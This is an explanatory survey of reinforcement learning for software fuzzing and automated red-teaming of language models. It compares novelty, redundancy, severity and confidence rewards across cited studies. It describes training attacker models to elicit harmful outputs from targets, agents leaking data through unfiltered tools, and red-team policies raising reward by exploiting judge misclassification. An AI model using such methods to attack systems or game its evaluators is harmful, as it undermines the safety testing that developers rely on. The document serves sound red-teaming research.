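# Reinforcement learning for fuzzing and adversarial prompt generation: novelty rewards, redundancy penalties and the comparison with random testing

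## Fuzzing, red-teaming and the parts of a search reward

Fuzzing tests a system by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 study by Miller and colleagues, whose "fuzz" program sent streams of random characters to other programs. Companies such as Google and Microsoft now fuzz their own software to find security holes before attackers do. In red-teaming, a similar practice for language models, people or other models write prompts meant to draw out toxic, dangerous or otherwise unwanted responses, so that developers can fix the model before release.

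Fuzzing and red-teaming are both searches for failures, which may be rare, among far more inputs than a limited budget of tests can cover. Ideally, each new test would expose a failure that earlier tests had not already found. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error under a numerical reward, can train a search to do this if the reward captures both failure and novelty. Such a reward is hard to design because a search rewarded only for failures tends to find one and repeat it, while a search rewarded too much for novelty drifts towards unusual but harmless inputs.

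### The test loop

Manès and colleagues describe existing fuzzers with a single loop. The fuzzer picks a configuration, typically a seed (an existing, well-formed input to modify), and generates test cases from it. It runs the target, meaning the program, model or agent under test, on each case. A bug oracle then decides whether the run broke a stated policy, which for the early fuzzers was simply that the target must not crash. Finally, the fuzzer may revise its stock of configurations based on the results, and the loop repeats until time runs out.

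How much a fuzzer can revise its configurations depends on the information it collects. A black-box fuzzer records only inputs and outputs, so it usually doesn't change its configurations. A grey-box fuzzer also collects partial information about the program's execution, such as which branches ran. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic directly, which takes much more computation per test.

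Red-teaming a language model uses the same loop as fuzzing, with different parts. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an attacker model writes a prompt, a defender model answers, and a judge scores the response as a violation or not. The judge is either a classifier or another model given a written question to answer. An attacker trained for this task is called a red-team policy.

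The update step can work without training a model. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built at Microsoft Research in which a language model writes each test and only a memory of past results is updated. For each risk category, the memory holds the number of tests $n$ and of failures $f$. To choose the next category, the system draws a random number for each one from a $\text{Beta}(f+1,\ n-f+1)$ distribution and takes the largest, a method known as Thompson sampling. Suppose one category has failed 6 of 10 tests, so its number comes from Beta(7, 5), with a mean of about 0.58. A second category has had no tests, so its number is uniform between 0 and 1. Between these two, the system still chooses the untested category about 42% of the time. The search therefore favors known weaknesses but keeps testing other categories. To justify its training, a policy has to outperform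 searches like this one as well as random testing.

### Random mutation and coverage guidance

*On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes how AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, makes its inputs. Its main stage has 32 mutators, whose changes range from flipping a single random bit to deleting a block of bytes. Each mutator has a fixed probability of being drawn (0.043 for the bit flip), regardless of the target program. AFL++ draws between 2 and 16 mutators, applies them one after another to a seed input, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, AFL++ saves the input for a person to inspect. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, AFL++ adds it to the corpus of seeds.

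That last rule accounts for much of AFL++'s effectiveness. If a program checks a file's header, then its length field, then its contents, random bytes will almost never pass all three checks at once. But once a mutant passes the header check, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. AFL++ therefore mutates inputs at random but is quite selective about which ones it keeps. This matters when a paper claims to beat "random fuzzing", because beating AFL++ is a stronger result than beating the same mutators without the corpus.

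Coverage guidance is also a simple novelty rule that doesn't measure severity. The fuzzer adds an input to the corpus if it reaches a new branch, whether that branch is harmless or dangerous. Users hope to find bugs along the way.

### Policies, rewards and exploration

Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*, wrote fuzzing down as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is a stretch of the input file. An action is a rule for rewriting the input. The policy is the mapping from states to (possibly random) choices of action, and training adjusts it to maximise the discounted sum of rewards

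$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{t+1},\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

in which the factor $\gamma$ makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Their fuzzer estimates the long-run value of every action and usually takes the best. With a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action at random instead. This is exploration, and without it the fuzzer would never find out that an action it had undervalued was good. The value of $\epsilon$ starts high and falls as training goes on.

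One of their rewards counts the basic blocks (runs of instructions without a branch) that the new input reaches and no earlier input did. If an input runs 40 blocks and earlier inputs had already run 37 of them, the reward is 3. If the same input is tried again, the reward is 0. This doesn't quite fit the mathematical framework, because the state is a piece of a file and contains no record of past tests, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards at different times. With any novelty reward, the policy's successes change what it will be rewarded for later.

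For language models the policy is itself a language model, and the action is a whole prompt. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, train theirs on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the instruction to the policy $\pi$, $x$ is the test prompt it writes, and $y$ is the target's response. $R(y)$ scores how bad the response is.

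The second term is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the pretrained model from which training began. It keeps the prompts close to natural language. A larger $\beta$ also preserves some variety, but Hong and colleagues found that it sharply reduced effectiveness, presumably because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that was not good at red-teaming.

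The third term is an entropy bonus. The quantity $-\log\pi(x|z)$ is large when the policy gave the prompt a low probability, so on average the bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over many prompts. The $B_i$ are novelty rewards, which shrink the more a prompt resembles earlier ones in wording or meaning. An optimisation algorithm then uses the combined reward to update the policy's weights. A common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each output against others generated for the same input prompt.

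### Severity and the judge's confidence

A severity score grades how bad a violation is, while a judge's confidence is the probability that a violation occurred. Papers often use confidence as the reward where a reader might expect severity. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, $R(y)$ is a classifier's probability that the response is toxic. Beutel and colleagues ask a language model a yes-or-no question about the response and use the probability of "yes" as the reward, averaging it with a moderation classifier's score when the goal is unsafe content. With rewards like these, an unmistakable but mild insult might score 0.99 and dangerous instructions surrounded by caveats only 0.6, so a policy trained on those scores would learn to elicit insults.

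Attack success rate (ASR), the usual summary figure, is the share of tests that the judge counts as violations, so it doesn't measure severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses seven levels to grade what a tool-using agent did. L0 means no harmful effect, and L1 means a blocked attempt. L2 and L3 are reversible and irreversible actions, respectively, that affect only the current user. At L4 the effect reaches another party or shared state, at L5 the action grants someone new access, and L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

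In one test on GPT-4o mini, a filter that removed risky tools cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 0%, but one episode still reached L4 because the agent passed the data out through a tool the filter had left in place. A second defence lowered ASR from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. That rise could easily be chance, since there were about fifty episodes. The first result is firmer, because a single episode is enough to show that data can leak even when ASR is 0%.

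Harms in the same category can also differ in severity. A privacy harm may be a draft that the user can delete or a disclosure that nobody can take back. A search that covers every category could still find only mild cases in each.

Some recent scores keep severity and confidence separate until the last step. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), each judge rates severity as low, medium or high, and only the judges that found harm contribute a rating. The final penalty scales with both severity and the judges' agreement. Zhang and colleagues have their judge return severity (1 to 5) and confidence (0 to 1) as separate fields. They set the risk of every non-failure to 0 and score each failure on a five-point scale, with weights of 0.35 for severity, 0.25 for how widely the harm spreads, 0.20 for reproducibility and 0.20 for confidence.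 A fall in confidence from 1.0 to 0.5 therefore lowers the score by half a point, about as much as a fall of 1.4 points in severity. This weighting may be sensible for deciding which findings a person should read first, but as a training reward it would bring back some of the preference for clear-cut cases.

### Novelty, redundancy and coverage

A novelty reward increases the more a test differs from earlier tests under a stated measure of similarity. A redundancy penalty withholds or subtracts reward when a test repeats an earlier one or another in its own batch. The two are often equivalent. If $m$ is the similarity to the nearest earlier test, adding $1-m$ to the reward and subtracting $m$ from it differ only by a constant, so a policy that writes one prompt at a time will end up with the same preferences under either.

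Randomness does not guarantee novelty. A policy that draws uniformly from a thousand prompts it has already tried has high entropy but never produces anything new. Hong and colleagues add novelty rewards to their entropy bonus because a policy can remain random while repeating a few effective prompts it has used before. *CDE* (2025), a method for adding curiosity to the training of language models, uses another quantity, the average improbability of a sentence under the model that wrote it. This measures how surprising the sentence is given the model's current behaviour, without comparing it with a record of past outputs.

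The reward also depends on which tests a new one is compared with. A batch of four prompts on unrelated topics is varied, but the search has stalled if the policy writes the same four every time. Four rewordings of one new idea may all differ from earlier prompts and still be redundant with each other. Hong and colleagues compare each prompt with everything the policy has generated during training. Beutel and colleagues let the policy make several attempts in sequence and reward it for differing from its own past attempts. Comparing only with recent batches takes little compute, but an old test counts as new again once its batch is no longer included.

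All of this depends on how similarity is measured, and software fuzzing shows how a poor measure can mislead. Fuzzers often produce many crashes from the same bug, so the duplicates have to be removed. A common method groups crashes by the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash. Manès and colleagues describe millions of Internet Explorer crashes that a tool named RETracer reduced to a single bug by tracing each bad value back to the function that produced it. The call-chain method sorted the same crashes into many groups. A search rewarded for each new group would have scored highly for novelty after finding only one bug.

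Coverage is the share of a defined space that the tests have reached. For a program, the space might be its branches. For a language model, someone has to define the space first. Zhang and colleagues use 12 risk categories and 9 capabilities, which gives 108 cells. Their opening scan visits each category once, so its 12 tests cover every category but, counting each test's primary labels, at most 12 of the 108 cells. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which list it is based on. Coverage is also measured over the whole set of tests, whereas novelty is scored one test at a time, so a policy can keep earning novelty rewards for a long time while exploring only one small part of the space.

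### What "random" means in a comparison

A random baseline is the untrained search against which researchers compare a trained one. Three quite different things go by this name.

Random mutation, as in AFL++, makes arbitrary edits to an existing input. It uses almost no information about the target, but it can still work well when the inputs come from a coverage-guided corpus.

Random combination assembles a test by drawing one item at random from each of several prepared lists, such as topics, personas and formats. People who knew what tends to work wrote the lists, so even random draws benefit from their knowledge. If a learned search picks from the same lists, comparing it with this baseline shows how much learned selection improves on random selection.

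Sampling from an untrained generator means asking an ordinary language model for test prompts without training it on the target's responses, as in Hong and colleagues' zero-shot baseline. Beutel and colleagues describe the typical result as varied prompts that seldom succeed, so this kind of baseline tends to score well on diversity and poorly on ASR. Hong and colleagues' few-shot baseline is a borderline case because it already uses feedback, showing the generator earlier prompts and favouring those that drew more toxic responses.

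Zhang and colleagues compare their loop with replaying a fixed list of prompts, which is not random search, and report that the loop found more failures and higher average risk for every target that had a baseline. But the replay also lacks the model that rewrites the seed prompts, so most of the gain could come from the rewriting rather than from choosing where to search next. Comparing the loop with uniform random draws from its 12 categories and 12 strategies, with the same model writing the prompts, would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the failure rates of a search that returns to weak spots do not estimate how often the target fails in ordinary use.

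### Adding, multiplying and setting a threshold

Suppose a designer measures each test's severity $s$ and its similarity $m$ to the nearest earlier test, both between 0 and 1. The four tests below are invented for illustration. A is a severe failure and nearly a copy of an earlier one. B is moderately severe and quite new, C is new and almost harmless, and D is severe and moderately similar to an earlier test.

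| Test | $s$ | $m$ | $s$ alone | $s+(1-m)$ | $s(1-m)$ | $1-m$ added only if $s\ge 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.480 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.400 | 1.30 |

They rank A, D, B, C by severity alone. Training on severity alone pushes the policy to write A repeatedly, because the reward doesn't fall for repetition. This loss of variety is called narrowing, or mode collapse.

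The sum ranks them B, D, C, A. The top two look right, but harmless C now beats severe A and scores three quarters as much as B. This is a problem because harmless novelty is easy to produce and practically never runs out. Suppose one policy always writes tests like C, scoring 1.05 each time. Another writes a test like B half the time and otherwise a dud with $s=0$ and $m=0.5$, for an average of 0.95. Training on the sum favours the first policy, even though its tests are harmless.

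Weighting the terms can fix this particular case. With a reward of $s+\lambda(1-m)$, A scores higher than C once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.89. But the right weight depends on how the two scores are distributed, which shifts during training. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with fixed weighted sums, which are common but fragile because a signal that is always available can outweigh one that is rare and more faithful.

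The product also ranks them B, D, C, A, so C still beats A. But C's reward is now about a fifth of B's, and the half-successful policy averages 0.24 against 0.095 for the harmless one. With the product, the policy learns that it needs both severity and novelty. A's reward falls to just a twentieth of its severity. This matters little in a search for unknown failures, but someone checking whether a patch really worked may want near-copies of A.

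The threshold rule always gives $s$ and adds the novelty reward only when $s$ is at least 0.5. C falls to 0.10, and the order becomes B, D, A, C. This is close to the advice of Masud and colleagues, who recommend gates or constraints so that a secondary reward cannot make up for a failed main check. Below the threshold, new and repeated tests both receive only $s$, so a policy that has not yet found any failure gets no reward for trying something different. Against a well-defended target, that could be most of the training. The reward also jumps at the threshold. With $m=0.2$, a test at $s=0.50$ receives 1.30 and one at $s=0.49$ receives 0.49, a large difference for a 0.01 change in the judge's score.

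As a compromise, *CDE* caps the curiosity bonus at a fraction of the main reward, because simply adding the bonus can be unstable. With a cap of half of $s$, the four tests score D 1.20, A 0.95, B 0.90 and C 0.15. The reward has no abrupt jumps and C still scores lowest, but the near-copy A now scores slightly higher than the new failure B.

None of these rules works well if $m$ is inaccurate. If the policy rewords A so that a crude similarity measure gives 0.3 instead of 0.95, the same known failure earns 1.60 under the sum and the threshold rule and 0.63 under the product, more than any test in the table.

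## Program fuzzers rewarded for new code coverage

Code coverage is a convenient reward for training a fuzzer because an instrumented program reports it after every run. The fuzzer gets feedback without waiting for a crash or for a person to judge the result. But almost every input runs some of the same code, such as the start of the parser, and a reward that counts this code can train a fuzzer to keep running it. Fuzzers trained on coverage differ mainly in how they deal with this common code.

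### Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing

Böttinger and colleagues tested their fuzzer on pdftotext, a program that extracts text from PDF files, using a single 168 kB file as the seed. At each step, the fuzzer reads 32 bytes from a random place in the file and uses them as the state. It then picks an action, such as flipping random bits, inserting a token from a dictionary, shuffling bytes, or copying or deleting the bytes it just read.

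A neural network estimates $Q(x,a)$, the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $x$. The basic Q-learning update moves this estimate towards what the fuzzer has just observed:

$$Q(x_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(x_t,a_t)+\alpha\Big(r_t+\gamma\max_a Q(x_{t+1},a)-Q(x_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Suppose the current estimate of an action's value is 50, the reward is 8, the best estimate in the next state is 52, and $\gamma=0.9$. The new observation gives a value of $8+0.9\times 52=54.8$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate rises to 50.48. The neural version also moves the estimate toward 54.8, by adjusting the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between 54.8 and 50. The fuzzer then returns to the original seed, so its mutations never build on each other as they do in AFL++.

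The random baseline chose uniformly from the same actions. After each fuzzer had generated 1,000 inputs, Böttinger and colleagues compared the rewards accumulated over the last 500. The trained fuzzer earned 7.75% more than the baseline when the reward was coverage and 7% more when it was execution time. Training on a combination of both rewards raised execution time by 11.3%. These are gains in reward, not in bugs found, and Böttinger and colleagues don't say how many runs they are based on. The 7.75% is the best of six results from networks that differed only in their activation function (the function each unit applies to its input), and the worst was 1.3%. They call their evidence "preliminary", which seems right.

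Rewarding the fuzzer for reaching basic blocks that no earlier input had reached gave no improvement over random choice. The 7.75% improvement came from a version that kept no record of earlier inputs and scored each test by the number of distinct blocks it ran. A likely reason is that small changes to a single file soon run out of new blocks to reach. After that, nearly every test scores 0 under the novelty reward whichever action the fuzzer takes, so it has nothing to learn from. Without the record, the fuzzer gets a steady signal, but a repeated test scores as well as it did the first time. The experiment is therefore evidence that a fuzzer can learn to run more code per test, but it doesn't show that a fuzzer can learn to run new code.

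### A browser fuzzer that repeated itself

*Reinforcement learning guided fuzz testing for a browser's HTML rendering engine* (Sablotny, Jensen and Singer, 2023) describes a fuzzer for Firefox trained with a similar reward. One neural network generates HTML, and a second, trained by Q-learning, selects which tag to insert next. The reward is 0 until the page reaches 12,000 characters. After that, it is the number of basic blocks the page triggers divided by the average for pages the first network generates alone.

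Sablotny and colleagues trained 15 agents in each of their two best configurations and compared them with PyFuzz2, a generator built by hand from HTML's grammar. The comparison used batches of 128 tests with no time limit. In the better configuration, three of the 15 agents covered more blocks than PyFuzz2's best batch. The best agent reached 57,993 blocks, a gain of 7.7%, while another reached only 36,678. The weak agents seemed to have settled on repeatedly inserting simple display tags. In the second configuration, no agent beat PyFuzz2's best batch.

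The paper's headline gain is larger, at 18.5% in the abstract and 18.9% in the text. This gain appears to come from adding the blocks that only the agent reached, 10,206 at most, to PyFuzz2's total. But running both fuzzers takes twice as many tests as running one, and a second batch from PyFuzz2 would also have reached some new blocks. The 7.7% gain is a better measure of what training achieved, though it is the best of 15 attempts.

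For future work, Sablotny and colleagues propose training the agent while it fuzzes instead of beforehand, and lowering the reward for code that tests have already executed repeatedly. The agent's rewards would then fall if it kept testing the same area of the code.

### How CovRL-Fuzz weights rare code

*CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) uses a reward of roughly this kind to fuzz JavaScript engines, the programs that run JavaScript in browsers and other applications. Random edits to JavaScript mostly produce programs that the engine rejects. A language model trained on code makes fewer errors but tends to write ordinary code. Eom and colleagues tried replacing random token edits with each of four off-the-shelf language-model mutators. Coverage of V8, Chrome's engine, fell by 12% and 17% with two of them and rose by 4% to 5% with the other two.

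CovRL-Fuzz hides some tokens of a seed program and has a small language model, CodeT5+, fill the gaps. The engine under test runs the result. If the test reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus, as AFL does, and also scores it for training. About every two and a half hours, fuzzing stops for ten minutes of training. One copy of the model learns to predict the reward, and the copy that writes the mutations is then trained on those predictions with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A penalty keeps the new mutator close to the previous one.

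The reward is $-1$ for a program with a syntax error and $-0.5$ for one with a semantic error, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist. A valid program receives a coverage score, in which each code location $i$ has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\log\frac{N}{1+DF_i}.$$

$DF_i$ is the number of seeds that have reached the location. $M$ is the size of the coverage map and only sets the scale. The formula comes from text search, where it gives uncommon words more weight than common ones. Each location counts once per test, so repeating a statement doesn't raise a program's score.

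To see why rarity should matter, suppose that 900 of 1,000 tests have reached branch A and only 2 have reached branch B. The fuzzer has already tried 900 variations on the route through A, so another one probably won't reveal much. It has tried little beyond B, so small changes to a test that gets there may well reach new code. With $N=1000$ and the scale factor left out, the weights are $\ln(1000/901)\approx 0.10$ for A and $\ln(1000/3)\approx 5.8$ for B.

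A test that runs 40 branches as common as A and 5 as rare as B has a weighted sum of about 33, while one that runs 100 branches as common as A has a sum of about 10. A simple count would rank the second test higher, by 100 to 45. B also keeps most of its value after the first visit, whereas under the novelty reward of Böttinger and colleagues it would be worth nothing from the second visit on.

This example uses the number of tests for $N$, as is usual in text search. Eom and colleagues define $N$ as the number of distinct code locations reached so far, which is typically much larger. With $N=50{,}000$ the weights become 4.0 and 9.7, so the rare branch counts only 2.4 times as much as the common one.

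The fuzzer then takes the logarithm of the weighted sum $S$ and applies a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the result is $S/(1+S)$, and the fuzzer raises anything below 0.5 to 0.5. Doubling $S$ from 9 to 18 lifts the reward only from 0.90 to 0.95. Every valid program scores between 0.5 and 1, at least 1.5 more than a syntax error. That difference is three times the whole range available for coverage, so the mutator gains much more from writing valid programs than from reaching rare code.

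The weights change as the fuzzer learns. CovRL-Fuzz scores each test with the weights from the previous training cycle. When it updates the weights, it keeps 60% of the old value so that the reward doesn't shift abruptly. In experiments on V8, keeping part of the old weights gave about 4% more coverage than replacing them completely.

### How much the rarity weights contributed

Eom and colleagues compared several mutators inside the same AFL-based fuzzer, running each five times for five hours. The table gives the change in total coverage relative to random token edits.

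| Mutator | V8 | JavaScriptCore | ChakraCore | JerryScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ as released | +4.9% | +13.1% | +3.7% | −4.9% |
| Fine-tuned on JavaScript, no reward | +14.9% | +17.3% | +13.8% | +26.3% |
| Reward of 1 for any new coverage | +7.0% | +31.0% | +12.4% | +25.9% |
| Reward for share of known code covered | +13.7% | +15.8% | +13.1% | +25.6% |
| Rarity-weighted reward | +38.3% | +55.7% | +17.2% | +34.2% |

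Averaged over the four engines, fine-tuning on JavaScript without any reward gained 18% over random edits, about half of the 36% gained with the rarity-weighted reward. The two simpler coverage rewards averaged gains of 19% and 17%, almost the same as fine-tuning alone.

The last two rows of the table seem to support weighting by rarity, though some of the gain may come from a difference in how the two rewards treat valid programs. The rarity-weighted reward gives them at least 0.5, while the share-of-code reward has no such floor. A valid program that covers a tenth of the known code earns only 0.1 under the share-of-code reward, so the incentive to avoid errors is weaker. On V8, 74% of tests failed under that reward and 62% under the rarity-weighted one. Adding the same floor to the share-of-code reward would show how much of the gain comes from the floor.

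In the main comparison, each fuzzer had five 24-hour runs per engine, using three CPU cores and the same 100 seeds. CovRL-Fuzz covered more code than all its competitors on all four engines. Its lead over Token-Level AFL, which makes random token edits under coverage guidance, ranged from 17% on ChakraCore to 86% on V8. It found 13 distinct bugs, compared with 4 for Token-Level AFL. Higher coverage didn't always lead to more bugs, however. Another fuzzer, Montage, covered more code than plain AFL on three engines but found no bugs. The 24 hours included CovRL-Fuzz's training time but didn't account for its three GPUs, which random token edits don't need.

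When the mutator trained for three passes over the data per cycle instead of one, its error rate on V8 fell from 62% to 57%, but coverage fell too, by 7%. Eom and colleagues attribute the drop in coverage to overfitting, which may limit the variety of tests.

### Choosing where to mutate

In *CLUTCH CONTROL*, Foley, Maffeis and colleagues (2025) choose the mutation at random and train only the choice of where in the program to apply it. Their method, CLUTCH, is a combinatorial bandit, which picks several options at once (here seven locations), receives one reward for the whole set, and doesn't plan further ahead. An invalid test scores $-1$, while a valid one scores 1, plus up to 1 for the complexity of its control flow, plus a coverage term based on how much the test changes the running variance of each branch's record.

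The coverage term also favours rare branches. If each test is recorded only as hitting or missing the branch, one more hit on a branch reached by 2 of 1,000 tests changes the variance by about 0.001. For a branch reached by 900, the change is about 0.00008. The first change is about 12 times the second, but both are tiny next to the reward of 1 that any valid test receives, and they shrink further as the number of tests grows. A bandit with this reward would probably learn mainly to produce valid tests.

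Foley and colleagues added CLUTCH to three JavaScript fuzzers and compared them with the same fuzzers choosing locations at random. They ran each fuzzer on three engines for 24 hours, five times. The share of valid tests rose in all nine fuzzer-engine pairings, by 20.3% on average. Coverage per test rose in six of the nine, with an average gain of 8.9% across all pairings. They report a "limited and mixed" effect on total coverage, averaging 2.3%, partly because calling a neural network for every test slows the fuzzer down.

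Measuring coverage per test favors slow fuzzers. Early tests find most of the coverage, so a fuzzer that runs fewer tests in 24 hours has a similar total but a higher average per test. Comparing fuzzers at equal test counts avoids this. Over 10,000 tests on V8, one of the original fuzzers and its CLUTCH version reached a comparable number of branches, though the CLUTCH version reached each branch more often. On this evidence, a trained choice of location makes tests valid more often than a random choice does, but it doesn't clearly cover more code.

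*FunFuzz* (2026) evolves programs with a language model instead of training a policy. Because new coverage becomes scarce late in a run, it multiplies the score for new coverage by a larger factor once total coverage passes 80% of the highest value seen in past runs. A similar multiplier in a trained fuzzer could stop the coverage term from fading, though it would make the reward less stable.

### Coverage rewards for processors

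Hardware fuzzers run short machine-code programs on a simulated processor and on a reference model, then look for differences in the results. Rostami, Chilese and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Random Inputs*, trained a language model of the GPT-2 family to write such programs. It first learned from about 500,000 samples of compiled Linux code. In a round of reinforcement learning, its reward was then the number of instructions minus five times the number of invalid ones, so a program of 20 instructions with 2 invalid scores 10. A final round gave a bonus to programs that raised coverage and a negative reward to those that didn't.

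Three 24-hour runs compared the trained fuzzer, ChatFuzz, with TheHuzz, an established coverage-guided fuzzer that mutates programs. After 1,800 tests on the RocketCore processor, ChatFuzz had covered 75.0% of the design's conditions and TheHuzz 67.4%. After 199,000 tests, ChatFuzz had covered 79.1% and TheHuzz 76.7%. ChatFuzz's lead had shrunk from 7.6 to 2.4 percentage points, so its main advantage was speed.

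Rostami and colleagues put that advantage at 34.6 times, with 52 minutes to reach 75% coverage against about 30 hours for TheHuzz, which is longer than the 24-hour runs. However, the 52 minutes appear to exclude training. The final training round made up to 15 passes over 51,200 prompts. If each pass simulated one program per prompt, that round ran as many as 768,000 simulations, nearly four times the number of tests in the longest comparison. Training could still be worthwhile for a team that reuses the model on later versions of a processor, but for a single test campaign the speed-up would be much smaller or might disappear.

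*Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) describes the amount of training this requires as a general obstacle to hardware fuzzing and proposes using emulators to speed up execution. In *HiFuzz*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) use one agent to lay out the program and another to fill in the instructions, and combine an adaptive coverage reward with feedback from a model of the code's meaning. They report better coverage and bug detection than existing fuzzers on three RISC-V processors.

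### What carries over to language models

Much of the training method carries over directly to red-teaming. CovRL-Fuzz's mutator is a language model trained with PPO and kept close to an earlier version of itself, much like a red-team policy under a KL penalty. Rarity weights also work wherever tests fall into countable groups. If 900 of 1,000 successful prompts draw out insults and 2 draw out private data, the same formula weights the next privacy failure more heavily than the next insult.

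Code coverage does not work as a novelty reward for testing language models. A program's branches exist before testing begins, and instrumentation records which of them a test ran, so two files that look quite different count as repeats if they take the same path. A language model performs essentially the same operations in the same order for every prompt, harmless or not, so the lines of code it runs reveal almost nothing about its behaviour. Researchers have to choose a substitute, such as distance between embeddings or a list of harm categories, and they do not agree on which. Some work drops coverage from the reward altogether. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, keeps the fuzzer's mutations and uses a bandit to choose among them, but bases the reward on the hallucinations induced.

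The check on the result is also weaker for language models. A JavaScript engine rejects invalid programs by fixed rules, but a language model's responses are often judged by another model. Masud and colleagues similarly distinguish rewards from tools such as compilers and coverage meters, which don't depend on any model, from those of learned evaluators, whose scores may drift as models change. A red-team policy can also raise its reward by finding responses that the judge misclassifies. A coverage meter is harder to exploit in this way, though a fuzzer can still reach new code without finding bugs.

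Program fuzzing mostly doesn't measure severity. Fuzzers usually record only whether a crash occurred, and the coverage rewards described here don't include even that. CovRL-Fuzz found both out-of-memory errors and heap buffer overflows, which can corrupt memory and sometimes let an attacker take control, but neither kind of bug added to its reward. Of the two new processor bugs that ChatFuzz found, one can make a processor execute outdated instructions, while the other only leaves entries out of a debugging log. Rostami and colleagues had to inspect the differences by hand to tell the two bugs apart. A red team that wants its policy to prefer the worse of two failures has to include a severity score in the reward, and program fuzzing offers little guidance on how to build one.

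## Rewarding success alone: how the red-team policy narrows

The simplest way to train a red-team policy is to reward it whenever the judge counts the target's response as a violation. Researchers have done this with language models since 2022. The policy usually gets much better at eliciting violations, but its prompts usually become more alike. Two studies from November 2026 try to measure that loss of variety and trace its cause.

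### The first experiments

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, as both the test generator and the target chatbot. A smaller version of Gopher classified each reply as offensive or not. Before fine-tuning the generator, they prompted it for questions to ask someone and collected half a million. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 questions.

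They then fine-tuned the generator on the questions that had worked and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. With natural logarithms, the reward is 2.3 at $r=0.9$ and 4.6 at $r=0.99$, so it favours clearly offensive replies more strongly than $r$ itself would. To stop the policy from settling on a single high-scoring question, they penalised KL divergence from the fine-tuned generator, trying three penalty weights.

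| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Shown earlier successes as examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
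| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how much of a question's wording overlaps with its closest match among 1,000 others, so a higher score means more repetition. Lowering the KL weight from 0.40 to 0.35 doubled the rate of offensive replies and nearly halved the share of unique sequences. At 0.30, the policy mostly generated one kind of hypothetical question that drew offensive replies, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

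Perez and colleagues see a use for both varied and repetitive questions, because varied ones give coverage and repetitive but effective ones imitate a determined adversary. That seems reasonable, but a developer shouldn't read a 42.3% failure rate as eleven times as much information about the chatbot as a 3.7% rate, since most of the failures behind the higher figure probably come from the same weakness.

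A method that needed no reinforcement learning also did about as well as the most cautious of the three policies, the one with a KL weight of 0.40. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher wrote questions after seeing examples that strongly favoured earlier successes. Of these questions, 13.4% drew offensive replies, with almost no loss of variety (Self-BLEU was 33.7, against 32.5 without the examples). However, 36% of those questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% of the trained policy's. Insulting a chatbot is an easy way to get an insult back, so the trained policy may have been finding less obvious failures. None of the untrained methods drew offensive replies at a rate close to 42%.

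*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment on a small scale with GPT-2 Large. Reinforcement learning raised one policy's rate of offensive replies from 42% to 69%, and its Self-BLEU, where higher means less diverse, from 51 to 59. A policy that started at 3.7% reached only 4.2%, and its Self-BLEU fell from 45 to 39. Each is a single result, but they fit the idea that a policy narrows because it has learned prompts that work.

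### AdvGRPO and its token-level remedies

Models and training methods have changed a great deal since then, but the trade-off has not gone away. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, a method developed at Microsoft that trains a red-team policy with GRPO. For each harmful request in AdvBench, a public list of such requests, the policy writes a group of eight prompts. The target, GPT-4.1, answers each one. GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge, and scores each answer as

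$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},$$

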